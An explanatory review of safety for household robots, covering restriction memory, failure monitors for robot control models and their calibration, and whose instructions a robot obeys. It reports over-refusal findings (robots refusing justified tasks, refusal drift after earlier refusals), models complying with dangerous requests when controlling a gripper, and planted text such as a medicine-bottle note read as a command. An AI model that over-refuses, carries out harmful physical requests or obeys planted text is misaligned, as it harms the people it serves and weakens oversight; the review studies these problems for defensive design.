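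The underlying mistake is treating an attempted action, a completed action and a verified result as the same thing. Tsai and colleagues propose a safety memory that distinguishes between them. For each restriction, it records the object concerned, the evidence for the object's current condition and the evidence that would end the restriction. Each is a standing restriction, a safety rule that stays in force across tasks until an authorised person or verified evidence lifts it. A note that the robot has carried out the cleaning step doesn't lift it.

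They accept a new observation, a valid confirmation from a person, or a trusted physical model as evidence. For the tea, these could be a temperature reading, the parent's word that the mug has gone cold, or a calculation of how long a full mug takes to cool.

Parts of such a memory already exist. Tsai and colleagues cite SafeMem, which keeps track of objects after they leave the camera's view and has worked with a real robot arm. They also cite SafeManip, which forbids contact between a contaminated tool and a clean surface, but gets the tool's condition directly from a simulator. HD-Guard has almost no memory. Its larger model receives only the last two frames, and Pu and colleagues describe a hazard it missed because the important clues were in earlier frames.

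The proposal is untested. Tsai and colleagues suggest an experiment in which the final scene is always the same, but the robot has verified the cleaning, left it unfinished or only recorded it as complete. They would measure how much paint ended up on white fabric. They would also add similar-looking cloths, because a restriction is useless if the robot applies it to the wrong object.

Restrictions could also accumulate. A robot that can't easily verify that things are clean might run out of cloths it is allowed to use, and its owner might respond by lifting every restriction at once. Designers can reduce this risk by making evidence easier to get, for instance by counting a finished washing-machine cycle as proof that a cloth is clean.

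### Will stronger models solve the problem?

These weaknesses may be temporary. The models that Jindal and colleagues tested date from September 2025, and newer ones are considerably more capable. Models broke physical constraints less often when they had more time to reason. After extra training on only 200 examples, one of Google DeepMind's robot models broke them less often than any of the major models in the comparison.

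Google's *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2* describes a newer model that detects spills and slips from raw video instead of still images, and reports significant gains in following safety instructions. In July, Google DeepMind (2026) introduced ASIMOV-Agentic, a benchmark that tests how well a robot's reasoning model coordinates safety measures and resolves uncertainty. A model that rechecks ambiguous situations could reduce both false alarms and missed dangers.

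The main reply is that a model can recognise a danger and still act too late. Household hazards often develop within about a second, according to Pu and colleagues, and better reasoning tends to take longer. In ASIMOV-2.0, the smaller, faster models generally scored lower than the large ones. But longer reasoning isn't always better. The slowest VLM in Ravichandran and colleagues' comparison took 26.6 seconds per answer and was less accurate than the one that took 4.1 seconds.

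Judging when to intervene is difficult even without the delay. Gemini 2.5 Pro's estimates of the last moment at which someone could have prevented an injury shown on video were off by an average of 0.75 seconds, about the time a walking robot takes to cover a metre.

Tsai and colleagues add that recognizing a danger doesn't give the robot a safe way to respond. A robot that correctly decides not to deliver the tea still has to put the mug somewhere safe. Better models should help with that too, but only if the robot still has enough time and space to act when the model's answer arrives.

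Faster chips and smaller models trained to imitate large ones will shorten today's delay of three or four seconds. Until then, stronger models will help most with checking requests and plans, where a few seconds' wait does no harm. The approach of Brunke and colleagues works well within this limit because the slow model runs before the arm moves, and a fast filter then applies its output 45 times a second.

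Sudden changes need a check that doesn't wait for a VLM. Google DeepMind's *Responsibly advancing AI and robotics* describes models designed to stop work when they detect a person entering the robot's operating area, but warns that this is "not a guaranteed safety-rated system". On the tea errand, a VLM could establish before the robot sets off that a hot drink must stay at least a metre from the child. A distance sensor and a simple filter would then have to keep it that far away when she stands up.

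## Noticing that the robot's own control model is failing

A failure detector is a monitor meant to detect when the policy is no longer on course to complete its task. Suppose the robot reaches for the mug, misses the handle and sets off for the armchair with an empty hand. It hasn't exceeded any force or distance limit, and a check for hot drinks near children wouldn't raise an alarm. But a policy that can miss a mug without reacting could also miss the table when it puts one down.

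### Why a policy shows no sign of doubt

A policy always produces a movement and has no output that means "I don't know". *SAFE* (Gu, Ju and colleagues, 2025) shows VLAs that missed a grasp and went straight on to the placing movement, as if they were holding the object.

Some VLAs choose movements the way a language model chooses words, by giving each option a probability. Gu and colleagues used a real robot arm to test four ways of treating low probabilities as a sign of failure. They measured each by AUROC, the chance that a monitor gives a randomly chosen failed run a higher score than a randomly chosen successful one, so guessing would score 50%. The four versions scored 51% to 59% on familiar tasks and 46% to 54% on new ones.

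The probabilities that a control model assigns to its actions are a poor guide to whether it is failing. A low probability may only mean that several good options exist, such as passing a toddler on the left or the right. A high probability means that demonstrators usually moved this way, but the robot may still have failed to pick up the mug it was reaching for.

A failing robot doesn't always move strangely. In *How VLAs Fail Differently*, Gupta (2026) tested a policy called ACT on passing a cube between two simulated arms. ACT failed in 19 of 50 runs, mostly by making wrong movements that looked physically valid.

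### Four signals

Researchers therefore look for indirect evidence of failure. One sign is an unfamiliar input, which engineers commonly detect with two small neural networks. The first has random parameters that never change, and engineers train the second to copy its outputs on scenes from successful runs. The two networks' outputs differ more on scenes unlike those, so the size of the difference serves as an alarm score. However, a new rug can raise the score even if the policy still works well.

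Another signal is disagreement among sampled actions. The monitor runs the policy several times on the same observation and compares the action chunks. A simple measure of spread would be misleading, because it could also be high when half the samples pass a toddler on the left and half on the right. *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* (Römer, Kobras and colleagues, 2025) instead uses entropy, which stays low when the samples form a few tight groups and rises when they scatter.

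A monitor can also read the policy's activations, the intermediate numbers its network computes when choosing an action, and look for patterns that accompany failure. A second model can use the camera feed to assess whether the robot is making progress.

The table compares the four. Most of the times come from *REAP* (Liu, Qing and colleagues, 2026), and the VLM's time comes from *Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories* (Park, Li and colleagues, 2026). Both groups used powerful graphics cards, so a robot's onboard computer might be slower.

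| Signal | Access needed | Extra time per check | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfamiliar inputs | Camera images or the policy's encoding of them | 10 to 16 ms | Alarms at harmless novelty |
| Disagreement among actions | Permission to run the policy repeatedly | About 157 ms | Misses a policy that is consistently wrong |
| Internal activations | The inside of the policy's network | Under 1 ms | Depends on the network that may be failing |
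| Lack of progress | Camera images and the instruction | 2.3 s for a general-purpose VLM | Often notices only after the failure |

Activations are the signal that takes the least compute to monitor, but only the manufacturer, or someone it trusts with the model, can read them. Kim and colleagues also advise against relying on these latent representations.

### Sentinel, FIPER and SAFE

The first well-known monitor for this kind of policy was Sentinel, which Agia, Sinha and colleagues (2024) presented in *Unpacking Failure Modes of Generative Policies*. It uses separate detectors for two kinds of failure. A statistical test detects erratic behavior, in which the action chunks the policy proposes change sharply from one moment to the next. When the policy moves smoothly but gets nowhere, a VLM detects the failure by answering questions about progress from the video. According to *Deployment-Time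 Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026), Sentinel needs only a set of successful runs and a description of the task. Agia and colleagues accept that other kinds of failure may exist.

Römer and colleagues' monitor, FIPER, raises an alarm only when the scene is unfamiliar and the sampled actions are scattered, so a new rug alone shouldn't trigger it. They tested it on three simulated tasks and two real ones (folding a rope into a pretzel shape and pushing a chair). They changed objects and starting positions to make the policies fail.

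The results depended heavily on the settings. The best overall version caught 91% of failures but raised an alarm in 35% of successful runs. With a stricter threshold, it caught 72% and raised false alarms in 16%. A version that needed only one of the two signals to raise an alarm caught 93%, with false alarms in 57% of successful runs. Römer and colleagues suggest using this version where a failure could endanger people, but few families would put up with a robot that stopped during more than half of the chores it would have completed.

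SAFE detects failures from a VLA's activations. Gu and colleagues trained it on successful and failed runs of many tasks, hoping that failures on different tasks would produce similar activations. In some simulated tests, the activations of failing runs did cluster in what the researchers call a "failure zone". On a real robot arm doing 13 tasks, such as closing a drawer and putting a lid on a pot, SAFE's AUROC was 87% on tasks it had been trained on but only 64% on new ones.

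SAFE often raised an alarm before the point when a person watching the video said the run had gone wrong. On one simulated benchmark, it flagged 40% of the failures right after the first time step. Nothing had gone wrong by then, so the detector was probably responding to starting positions that the policy handles badly. Such a warning could still be useful, because a robot that gets it before lifting a mug of tea can leave the mug on the counter.

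### Newer detectors

Bhardwaj, Duan and colleagues (2026), in *Progress Probes P²*, use activations to estimate how much of a task remains. Their probe is a weighted sum of activations, trained only on successful runs. The label for each moment is the share of time remaining, which falls from 1 at the start to 0 at the end. During a new run, the monitor compares the probe's estimate $\hat\zeta_t$ with the share that should remain at time $t$ if a successful run lasts $\mu$ seconds on average:

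$$s_t = \hat\zeta_t - \left(1 - \frac{t}{\mu}\right).$$

Suppose the tea errand usually takes 40 seconds. After 20 seconds, half the errand should remain. If the probe's estimate is 0.8, the robot has only made the progress it normally makes in 8 seconds, and the score is 0.3. The monitor raises an alarm when the score passes a threshold.

The next table shows the share of failures that each of three monitors had caught by different points in simulated runs, with thresholds that gave false alarms in 5% of successful runs. Robometer is a VLM trained to estimate a robot's progress from video. Both Robometer and SAFE learned from examples of failure.

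| Share of the run elapsed | Progress Probes | SAFE (version with memory) | Robometer, fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 0% | 11% | 0% |
| 50% | 19% | 37% | 34% |
| 75% | 54% | 59% | 62% |
| 100% | 64% | 72% | 72% |

Progress Probes takes about 0.03 milliseconds and does nearly as well as monitors that are far slower or need failure data. But all three detect failures late. Halfway through, the best of them had missed 63% of the failures. Some of the delay is unavoidable with a progress score, because a robot has to fall behind before the monitor can detect a problem.

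On a real arm, Progress Probes had an average AUROC of 78% over six tasks, but only 26% on pouring coffee beans without spilling them, which is worse than guessing. Bhardwaj and colleagues suggest that a small spill takes up little of the image and may barely change the activations. The same could easily be true of spilled tea. When they trained the probe on other tasks instead, its score on the beans rose to 84%. Given such a large swing and only 20 runs per task, the scores for individual tasks probably aren't very reliable.

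Liu and colleagues' monitor, ReAP, assesses an action chunk before the robot executes it. One network learns to recognise scenes that lead to failure, and another predicts what the scene will look like after the proposed movement. In simulation, replacing the proposed chunk with one from another run of the same task reduced the predictor's balanced accuracy from 76% to 67%, so the predictor was using the movement. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of failures caught and the share of successes not flagged. The prediction takes an extra 14 milliseconds, which would leave time to cancel a bad chunk. Liu and colleagues recorded the alarms on a real robot but didn't use them to change what the robot did.

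If a robot carries a carrot perfectly and drops it at the last moment, labelling the whole run a failure trains the detector to treat good movements as bad. Park and colleagues' method, Hide-and-Seek, addresses this by searching each failed run for the moment that best separates it from the successful ones, without anyone having to mark it. The method then trains the detector to give higher scores after that moment than before it. In simulation, the detector's alarms came close to the moment of failure, and its balanced accuracy was 84%, compared with 71% for a vision-language model given the video.

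A monitor that uses only cameras suits a robot whose maker gives no access to its policy. *RoboMonitor* (Ajith, Narayanan and colleagues, 2026) describes one built at Siemens that takes 180 to 200 milliseconds. It learns first from 25 hours of ordinary robot recordings, then from as few as 52 labelled runs. In 40 real trials of packing reels, it detected 15 of 18 failures, and the robot recovered from 13 of those. The monitor never triggered a recovery by mistake, but no false alarms in 40 trials is still compatible with a true rate of about 7%, or nearly three a day for a robot that does 40 tasks a day.

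The last comparison covers tests on real robots only.

| Monitor | Tasks | Familiar tasks | New tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| FIPER | Folding a rope, pushing a chair | Balanced accuracy 85% and 96% | Not tested |
| SAFE | 13 tabletop tasks | AUROC 87% | AUROC 64% |
| Progress Probes | 6 tabletop tasks | AUROC 78% | AUROC 81% |
| ReAP | Folding cloth, stacking plates, picking up cubes | Balanced accuracy 71%, 90% and 80% | Not tested |
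| Hide-and-Seek | Cube tasks and kitchen tasks | Balanced accuracy 97% on both | Balanced accuracy 91% and 97% |
| RoboMonitor | Packing reels | 15 of 18 failures detected | Not tested |

A balanced accuracy of 97% means the miss rate and the false alarm rate add up to about 6%, which would be low enough for a detector to be useful in a home. But none of these tests took place in a private home, and results vary a lot between laboratories. One version of SAFE had a balanced accuracy of 99% on Park and colleagues' familiar cube tasks and 68% on Liu and colleagues' cube task, although both groups used the same family of VLA. The tasks and training data seem to matter at least as much as the detector.

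The type of policy also matters. Gupta compared three policies in 450 simulated runs, using only the commands they sent to the motors. VQ-BeT picks movements from a learned set of discrete options, ACT outputs continuous chunks of movement, and Diffusion Policy refines random noise into a smooth movement. The table gives the AUROC of three warning signs.

| Warning sign | VQ-BeT | ACT | Diffusion Policy |
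|---|---|---|---|
| Joint commands that keep reversing direction | 93% | 91% | 79% |
| Jerky movement | 88% | 69% | 41% |
| Commands above a speed limit | 69% | 52% | 41% |

Frequent reversals were a good sign of failure in all three, probably because a policy that hasn't settled on one movement alternates between several. Jerkiness helped with VQ-BeT but was useless with Diffusion Policy, whose movements stay smooth even when it fails. A manufacturer that replaces one type of policy with another may therefore need a different detector. Gupta calculated these scores over whole runs, so they don't show how early a warning would come. The policies were also small, and Gupta hasn't tested the types used in leading VLAs such as OpenVLA and π0.

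### Setting the alarm threshold

Each detector produces a score, and someone has to decide how high it may go before the robot reacts. Most of these groups use conformal calibration, which sets the threshold from a sample of successful runs. In its simplest form, with 99 runs and a target of false alarms in at most 5% of successful runs, it works like this:

1. Record 99 successful runs that played no part in training the detector.
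2. Write down the highest score in each run, since a single moment above the threshold is enough to cause an alarm.
3. Sort the 99 scores from smallest to largest.
4. Multiply 99 + 1 by 0.95, which gives 95, and use the 95th smallest score as the threshold.

For $n$ runs and a target rate $\alpha$, the rank is $(n+1)(1-\alpha)$, rounded up.

This works because, if a new successful run is the same kind of run as the 99 others, its highest score is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the ranking. It causes a false alarm only if it lands in the top five, which has a 5% chance.

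A robot that successfully completes 40 tasks a day would then raise about two false alarms a day, averaged over many possible sets of calibration runs. With any one set of 99 runs, the true false-alarm rate could easily be anywhere from 2% to 10%, or between one and four a day.

With fewer runs, the guaranteed limit on the false alarm rate is looser. A 5% limit needs at least 19 runs, because with fewer the required rank is higher than the number of scores. Römer and colleagues had 10 successful runs for each real task, which is too few to guarantee a rate below about 9%.

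### Why a new home breaks the guarantee

The argument holds only if the new run is of the same kind as the 99 calibration runs. If the manufacturer recorded those in its own test kitchens, a customer's dim hallway or glass table may raise the scores even when the robot is doing well. If a fifth of successful runs now exceed the threshold, the family gets eight false alarms a day, and no one could have predicted this from the calibration.

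In published tests, false alarms have exceeded the promised rates. When Gu and colleagues calibrated SAFE on some tasks and used it on others, this happened on three of five benchmarks. Römer and colleagues aimed for false-alarm rates between 1% and 10%, but the two kinds of threshold that come with a guarantee gave 13% and 16% in tests that included altered objects and layouts. The version that caught 91% of failures used a third kind of threshold, which has no guarantee.

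A manufacturer could recalibrate the detector in each home. At 40 tasks a day and the 56% success rate that Figure reported in rented homes, a robot would need four or five days to collect 99 successful runs. Someone would have to confirm that each run had succeeded, and the robot would be working without a properly calibrated detector in the meantime. The new calibration might also stop being valid if the family rearranged the furniture a week later.

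Conformal calibration uses only successful runs, so it doesn't limit how many failures a detector misses, even in a home identical to the test kitchen. For example, a detector that ignored the robot and drew one random number for each run would still meet the guaranteed false-alarm rate of 5% of successful runs after calibration, but it would miss 95% of failures.

Römer and colleagues point out that a guarantee about failures would require examples of failures. These are risky to collect and would have to resemble the failures that later occur in homes. A manufacturer that advertises a calibrated detector should therefore separately report the detector's measured miss rate and which failures it was measured on.

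### Failed tasks and dangerous ones

Even a perfect failure detector would be an incomplete safety monitor, because failing at a task and hurting someone are different things.

| | Nobody is harmed | Somebody is harmed |
|---|---|---|
| **The task succeeds** | The grandmother gets her tea | The robot neatly delivers a cup of bleach to someone who drinks it |
| **The task fails** | The robot drops a sock | The robot drops the mug on the child |

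None of the four signals would detect the bleach, because the cup and the room look familiar, the sampled actions agree, the activations match those of a successful delivery, and the robot arrives on time. Only a check on what is in the cup and who will drink it, such as the VLM checks on scenes and plans, might prevent the harm.

The progress monitor can also raise an alarm when the robot is behaving correctly. If the toddler sits down in the robot's path and the robot waits, it falls behind schedule and triggers the alarm. A system that responded by retrying the step would drive the robot towards her.

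Developers could narrow the gap by labelling a run as failed whenever it endangered someone, even if the task succeeded. Figure did something similar in its home trials by counting any safety intervention as a failure. But the detector would then need many examples of runs that completed the task while endangering someone. Developers would have to stage these with dummies or in simulation, and the network's inputs may then differ a lot from those in a real living room.

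Ordinary failures are also frequent enough to be a problem. At Figure's success rate, about 18 of 40 daily tasks would fail. A detector that caught 64% of those failures, with a 5% false alarm rate, would raise about 11 real alarms and one false one each day. That ratio is far better than the one for VLM checks on rare dangers, but most of the real alarms would be about minor problems, such as socks and crooked towels. A robot that treated every alarm as an emergency would stop about a dozen times a day.

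Failure detectors are more useful for safety if the robot also considers what it is holding and who is nearby when an alarm goes off. A robot carrying a sock through an empty room can try again, but one carrying hot tea a metre from a child has reason to slow down at once and perhaps ask a person for help. ReAP's approach seems best suited to this because it can flag a movement before the robot makes it. Progress Probes caught failures on average 60% of the way through a run, which is 24 seconds into a 40-second errand, while spilled tea reaches the child in 0.3 seconds.

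The limits on speed and force therefore have to hold whether or not the failure detector raises an alarm. Speed limits are there to make collisions less harmful, and they do that even when a policy is failing undetected. They are useful for this even though, in Gupta's results, breaking them predicted failure no better than chance for two of the three policies.

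## Deciding whose instructions the robot should follow

Even a control model that works perfectly can do harm if it carries out the wrong person's instruction. Factories and laboratories strictly limit who can change a robot's settings. *Who Should I Believe?* (2025), a study of a family healthcare robot that contradicts what people remember, suggests such limits may not be practical at home. It found very little research on what should replace them.

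### How instructions come into conflict

| Conflict | Example | Why the robot can't simply obey |
|---|---|---|
| Two residents disagree | One wants the living room cooled, but the other is sitting there with a cold | Both have an equal say over the room |
| A guest contradicts the owner | A guest sends the robot into a room that the owner has closed to it | A guest may ask for errands but not change the owner's rule |
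| A child asks for something dangerous | A young child asks for a cup of wine, thinking it's juice | She doesn't understand the danger |
| A person refuses care | A grandmother refuses a wash that her son has scheduled | The son gave the order, but it's her body |
| One partner controls the other | A man tells the robot to report whenever his wife goes out | He may be the robot's registered owner |
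| Text reads like a command | A note on a medicine bottle says to give it to the baby | Nobody knows who wrote it |

The cooling and wine examples come from a benchmark in *LUDIUS* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026), built to test the social judgement of household robots. The guest example comes from Tsai and colleagues.

A robot can't deal with written commands by ignoring all text, because stop signs and warning labels legitimately limit what it should do, as *If you're waiting for a sign... that might not be it!* (2026) points out. A sensible rule is that text can make the robot more careful but can't give it tasks or permissions. A "hot" label could then slow the robot down, while the note on the medicine bottle would have no effect. Someone could still obstruct the robot with a false warning sign, but that would usually do less harm than a false permission.

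Control by a partner is harder to recognise. *Are Smart Home Devices Abandoning IPV Victims?* (2020) uses the US Justice Department's definition of domestic violence as a pattern of abusive behaviour that one partner uses to gain or keep control over the other. An abuser could use a robot's camera to follow a partner around the home, or its body to block a door. *LLM-Driven Robots Risk Enacting Discrimination, Violence, and Unlawful Actions* (2024) summarises a typology by Winkle and Mulvihill, in which abusers use a robot to spy on or hurt a partner, or damage a robot that the partner cherishes. Because the abuse is a pattern, each request may look harmless. For example, a man who asks when his wife will be home may be monitoring her or just planning dinner.

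### Why control models can't rank their sources

Tsai and colleagues explain that an owner's rule, a guest's request and the words on a label can all reach a VLA as language, with nothing to show which one it should follow. Some VLAs inherit a chat format that separates the developer's text from the user's. But this format doesn't guarantee that the developer's text takes priority in controlling the robot's movements, so adding "never enter the bedroom" to the prompt isn't enough to ensure the robot stays out.

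A more basic problem is that the instruction may have little effect on the robot's movement. *Not All Features Are Created Equal* (2026) describes tests of a VLA called π0.5 with and without instructions. On tasks where the objects made the goal fairly obvious, it succeeded in 91.0% of runs with the right instruction and 31.6% with none. On tasks where the scene left the goal unclear, its success rate fell from 92.6% with the instruction to 5.8% without it. A simple classifier could identify the type of instruction from the late layers of each model with over 99% accuracy, so the networks had encoded the instruction even when it barely influenced what the robot did.

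*Seeing Is Not Reaching* (2026) left the scene unchanged but asked for a different object. Three VLAs still moved the arm to where the scene's original task required. If a new request barely changes where the arm goes, a written prohibition is unlikely to be reliable either.

### Separating protections from tasks

Tsai and colleagues propose an "embodied instruction hierarchy", in which a VLA receives two separate inputs. The task input contains what the current user wants. The protection input contains the physical outcome to preserve, who established it and how far anyone may change it. What the robot sees can activate a protection or make it more specific, but can't rewrite it.

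Suppose the owner has told the robot not to enter the study but lets guests ask it to fetch things from other rooms. If a guest asks for a book from the study, the robot treats this as a task it can't carry out, and the rule about the study doesn't change. If the owner then allows one trip into the study, that exception shouldn't weaken any other rule.

The model could tell the two inputs apart by a learned tag on each piece of text, or by processing them in separate encoders. Nobody has yet shown that the distinction would survive further training, long conversations and the final conversion into movement. Tsai and colleagues therefore also want a system outside the model to check who may change a protection.

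*HearthNet* (2026) describes a smart-home system with a check of this kind. A policy file lists what each software agent may do with each class of device. Before an agent changes anything, a separate component compares the request with the file and issues a short-lived permit, called a lease. The lease names the agent, the device, the permitted operation and an expiry time. Devices reject any command whose lease is missing, has expired or doesn't cover that command.

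A robot could use leases in much the same way. For example, a guest's lease might cover fetching things from the kitchen and living room until midnight. Checking a request against the lease would be quick and easy to audit, and clever wording couldn't change the result. But the check would establish only that the guest may ask for things from the kitchen, not that a particular request is safe, such as handing a knife to the guest's toddler.

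Many homes lack even basic support for multiple users. *Synthesizing Smart Home Privacy Protection Mechanisms Across Academic Proposals and Commercial Documentations* (2025) found that only 28 of 86 smart-home products documented any way to share a device among users or give them different roles.

### Tests with conflicting users

LUDIUS contains 750 scored episodes set in six simulated weeks of household life. A model receives the robot's camera footage and what the residents say, then chooses the robot's words and actions, while another language model plays the residents. One group of 100 involves several people with different knowledge or wishes, and another 100 involve safety. The table shows the share of episodes each model passed and the share in which it at least attempted an appropriate response.

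| Model | Several people: passed | Several people: right attempt | Safety: passed | Safety: right attempt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 77% | 90% | 78% | 87% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 71% | 84% | 86% | 86% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 71% | 82% | 79% | 88% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 62% | 82% | 83% | 90% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 42% | 54% | 56% | 65% |

Every model did worst when several people were involved. Models were good at recalling facts about a resident (six of them averaged 87%) but much worse at working out what each person knew or believed (66%). The most common safety failure was trying to handle an emergency beyond the robot's abilities without fetching a responsible adult.

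These results probably overstate how well the models perform. The simulator tells the robot who is speaking, so no model could mistake a child's voice for her mother's. Simulated time also stops while the model generates its response.

Models did follow explicit household rules well, even unusual ones. Kim, Lee and colleagues reversed some rules, for example by having the robot serve children before elders. In 56 of the 57 cases where a model had passed under the original rule, it also passed under the reversed one. This is useful for an owner who writes sensible rules, but it also lets anyone who can edit the rules control the robot.

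General instructions about values work less well. *RobotValues* (Han, Kim and Jo, 2026) tested ten VLMs used in robotics on 8,707 household scenes, each with several reasonable actions that favoured different values. By default, the models tended to favour safety over privacy. When prompted to put a different value first, they chose a matching action only 13% to 25% of the time, compared with about 20% for random guessing.

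Most of these models were much smaller than the leading ones in LUDIUS, which may explain part of the difference. Training one of them on such choices also raised its score from 18% to 78%. Still, an owner who cares about privacy would do better to write "knock and wait before entering a bedroom" than "respect privacy".

### Refusing too little and too much

Chatbots usually refuse to help someone cause physical harm, but the same models often comply when they control a robot. In *Refuses in Chat, Complies with Arms*, Sun, Leet and colleagues (2026) gave seven leading models five dangerous requests, such as putting a can of compressed air on a burner. For each request, they changed only how the model responded.

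| How the model responded | Share refused |
|---|---|
| Wrote instructions for a user | 73% |
| Wrote a plan, having been told it controlled a robot | 84% |
| Wrote code for a simulated robot | 25% |
| Moved a simulated gripper, using camera images | 19% |
| Did the same with a list naming the objects | 18% |
| Moved a real gripper (six of the models) | 18% of 612 trials |

Some models misidentified the objects, while others named them correctly but didn't consider what would happen. Models went along with the burner request in 174 real trials and didn't mention pressure, explosion or flammability in any of them. They rarely reconsidered once they had started, and only 12 of 214 refusals on the real robot came partway through a task. Each request had only one wording, so the exact percentages could change with different phrasing.

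The comparison suggests a simple improvement, which is for the robot to put each request to a model as a written question before passing it to the controller. Given the object names, models writing a plan refused the three requests involving household objects (the can, a screwdriver in a toaster and a power bank in water) in 172 of 210 attempts, while models moving the gripper with the same list refused none of them. The check would help only if the robot had named the objects correctly, and failing to recognise them was the most common problem in the real trials. Researchers have also used prompts to make robot models carry out harmful acts, so this check can't be the only one.

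Refusing too often is also a problem. *When Robots Say No* (2025) compares refusal rules in simulation. A robot that always obeyed had an unsafe compliance rate of 70.2%. One that refused whenever the estimated risk was high cut this to 25.8%, with 10.6 refusals per episode, 91% of them justified. A trained policy cut it to 0.5% but refused 19.2 times per episode, and only 78% of those refusals were justified. Unjustified refusals rose from about one per episode to about four.

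Refusing some requests can also make a model more likely to refuse harmless ones later. *The Cold-Start Safety Gap in LLM Agents* (2026) tested this by inserting earlier refusals into the history of software agents and then giving them ordinary tasks. After 20 refusals, Llama-3.1-8B rejected 14.8% of the ordinary tasks, compared with none before, while a Qwen model with 30 billion parameters rejected 0.8%. If a home robot behaved like the Llama model, refusing a toddler's repeated requests for knives could lead it to refuse about six of the family's next 40 tasks. Designers can reduce this risk by clearing old refusals from the model's conversation history and storing standing restrictions separately.

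### Asking when unsure

Sometimes the robot only needs to ask what the person meant. *Robots That Ask For Help* (Ren et al., 2023) introduced KnowNo, the best-known method for this. In the paper's example, someone asks a robot to put "the bowl" in the microwave when a plastic bowl and a metal one are on the counter.

KnowNo turns each step of a plan into a multiple-choice question. The language model gives each possible action $a$ a confidence score $g(a)$, and the robot keeps every action that reaches a threshold $\delta$:

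$$C = \{a : g(a) \ge \delta\}.$$

If only one action remains, the robot carries it out. If several remain, it asks a person to choose. Suppose the plastic bowl scores 0.44, the metal bowl 0.41 and every other option less than 0.1. With a threshold of 0.2, both bowls remain, so the robot asks which one the person meant.

The threshold comes from conformal calibration, the method that also sets alarm levels for failure detectors. Engineers collect tasks with known correct plans. For each plan, they note the lowest score the model gave to any correct step. To get 95% of new plans right, they set the threshold so that about 95% of those lowest scores are at or above it. The guarantee applies only if the new tasks resemble the old ones. For a robot that does 40 tasks a day, it still allows up to two wrong plans a day on average.

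Asking for more certainty lowers the threshold, so more options remain and the robot asks more questions. *CoFineLLM* (Wang, Vorobeychik and Kantaros, 2025) reduces the number of questions by changing the model's training. When the correct action passes the threshold, the method adds a penalty based on how far the highest-scoring other option also exceeds the threshold. In the bowl example, the penalty would be based on 0.41 − 0.2 = 0.21. The model learns to separate the options more clearly, and in the paper's tests it needed less help than models trained in other ways.

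A family can also answer some questions in advance. In *COMMET* (2025), users look at examples of conflicts between people and a robot's task, choose the solution they prefer and rate how urgent each conflict is. The robot then compares new situations with these examples and uses a trained model when no example matches well.

None of these methods determines who has the right to answer. KnowNo detects uncertainty about what someone wants, so if a child clearly asks for the cup of wine, the robot would have only one option and would bring it without asking. Pre-recorded preferences have a similar gap because the person who recorded them may not be the person they affect.

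### Permission to approach

A robot can also bother or frighten someone who has given it no instructions. Meng and Cruz (2026) argue in *Initiation Safety* that a robot needs authorisation before its first social action that is hard to undo, such as speaking to someone, reaching towards them or stepping into their personal space. Many robots speak as soon as a score for the person's apparent interest passes a fixed level, but someone who glances at a robot while on the phone hasn't agreed to a conversation.

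The PAS system starts with small signals that are easy to take back. If a person makes brief eye contact, the robot turns its head towards them. If they keep paying attention, it turns its body. It may speak only after it has reached that second stage and the interest score has passed a threshold, which the household or venue can adjust. If the person looks away, the robot can go back a stage.

When Meng and Cruz replayed one recorded encounter, PAS waited about 10 seconds before speaking, compared with 3 seconds for a simple threshold. They have not yet run their proposed user study, and they leave reaching and approaching for later work.

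For a home robot, the approach matters more than the greeting, because a robot coming toward an older person could startle them into falling. PAS measures attention, which isn't the same as consent. A toddler may stare at the robot for minutes without wanting it any closer. The robot also needs an exception for emergencies, because it can't wait 10 seconds for eye contact before warning someone about a pan on fire.

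### A procedure for contested instructions

The following procedure combines these ideas. It hasn't been tried on a real robot.

1. **Identify the speaker.** The robot matches the voice with a face or a registered phone, and treats anyone it can't identify as a guest. Printed text and voices from a television don't count as speakers.
2. **Check the speaker's authority over this matter.** Adults decide about their own bodies, belongings and bedrooms. Parents decide for young children, and residents share decisions about shared rooms. A remote operator may do the job the household booked but not change its rules.
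3. **Check who could be harmed.** The robot does this even when the speaker has full authority, and considers what could happen if it does nothing.
4. **Act, ask, refuse or alert.** The robot acts if the speaker has authority and nobody else is at risk. It asks if the request is unclear or if people with equal authority disagree. It refuses, and offers a safer alternative, if the speaker lacks authority or someone else could be hurt. It alerts a responsible adult if a danger remains that it can't remove.

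The second step can run as ordinary software outside the model, as HearthNet's leases do. The first and third steps depend on learned models, so most mistakes will probably occur there.

Stopping needs a separate rule because obeying a stop by mistake usually does little harm, such as letting tea get cold, while lifting a restriction by mistake may lead to a child being scalded. Anyone, including a guest or a child, should therefore be able to stop the robot without proving who they are, but few people should be able to lift a restriction. A restriction that protects an adult should stay in place until that adult lifts it, and one that protects a child should stay until a parent does. Nobody in the home should be able to raise the limits on force and speed.

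One of this rule's three weak points is that stopping can itself cause harm, for example by spilling a hot drink. "Stop" therefore has to mean ending the task in the safest available way, which may take longer than freezing in place.

The robot may also confuse one voice with another. Suppose it mistakes a child for her mother once in 100 attempts. If the errors are independent, a child who asks 20 times has an 18% chance of getting a restriction lifted. If her voice is very similar to her mother's, she may succeed every time. The robot should therefore require a second proof of identity, such as confirmation on the parent's phone, before it lifts a restriction.

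The third is malicious stopping. Someone could keep halting the robot whenever it brings the grandmother her meals. The robot can't safely ignore even the fourth stop in an hour, because that one may be genuine. But it can tell her that somebody stopped the delivery, and alert a contact she has chosen if the stops continue.

### Three cases

In the first case, the robot is carrying hot tea to the grandmother when the four-year-old says, "Give it to me." The robot identifies the speaker as a child. She has no authority over her grandmother's drink, and the tea could burn her, so the robot refuses, offers water and keeps the mug out of reach. In the wine episode in LUDIUS, a robot that only refuses fails the test because the child can still reach the cup.

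The procedure can still work if the robot mistakes the child's voice for the grandmother's, because its cameras may show a child reaching for a hot drink. The case is harder if the child shouts "Stop!" while standing beside the mug. The robot should stop moving towards her, but it must still keep the tea away from her until it can put the mug down safely.

In the second case, the grandmother refuses the wash her son scheduled. He may arrange for the robot to offer help, but setting up the account doesn't entitle him to consent on her behalf. Her refusal affects only her, so the robot stops, tells her who scheduled the wash and asks whether she'd like it later. It tells her son about the refusal only if she has agreed to that. *Who Should I Believe?* warns that relatives may change a robot's settings without a user noticing, so the robot should also tell her about any change that affects her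 care.

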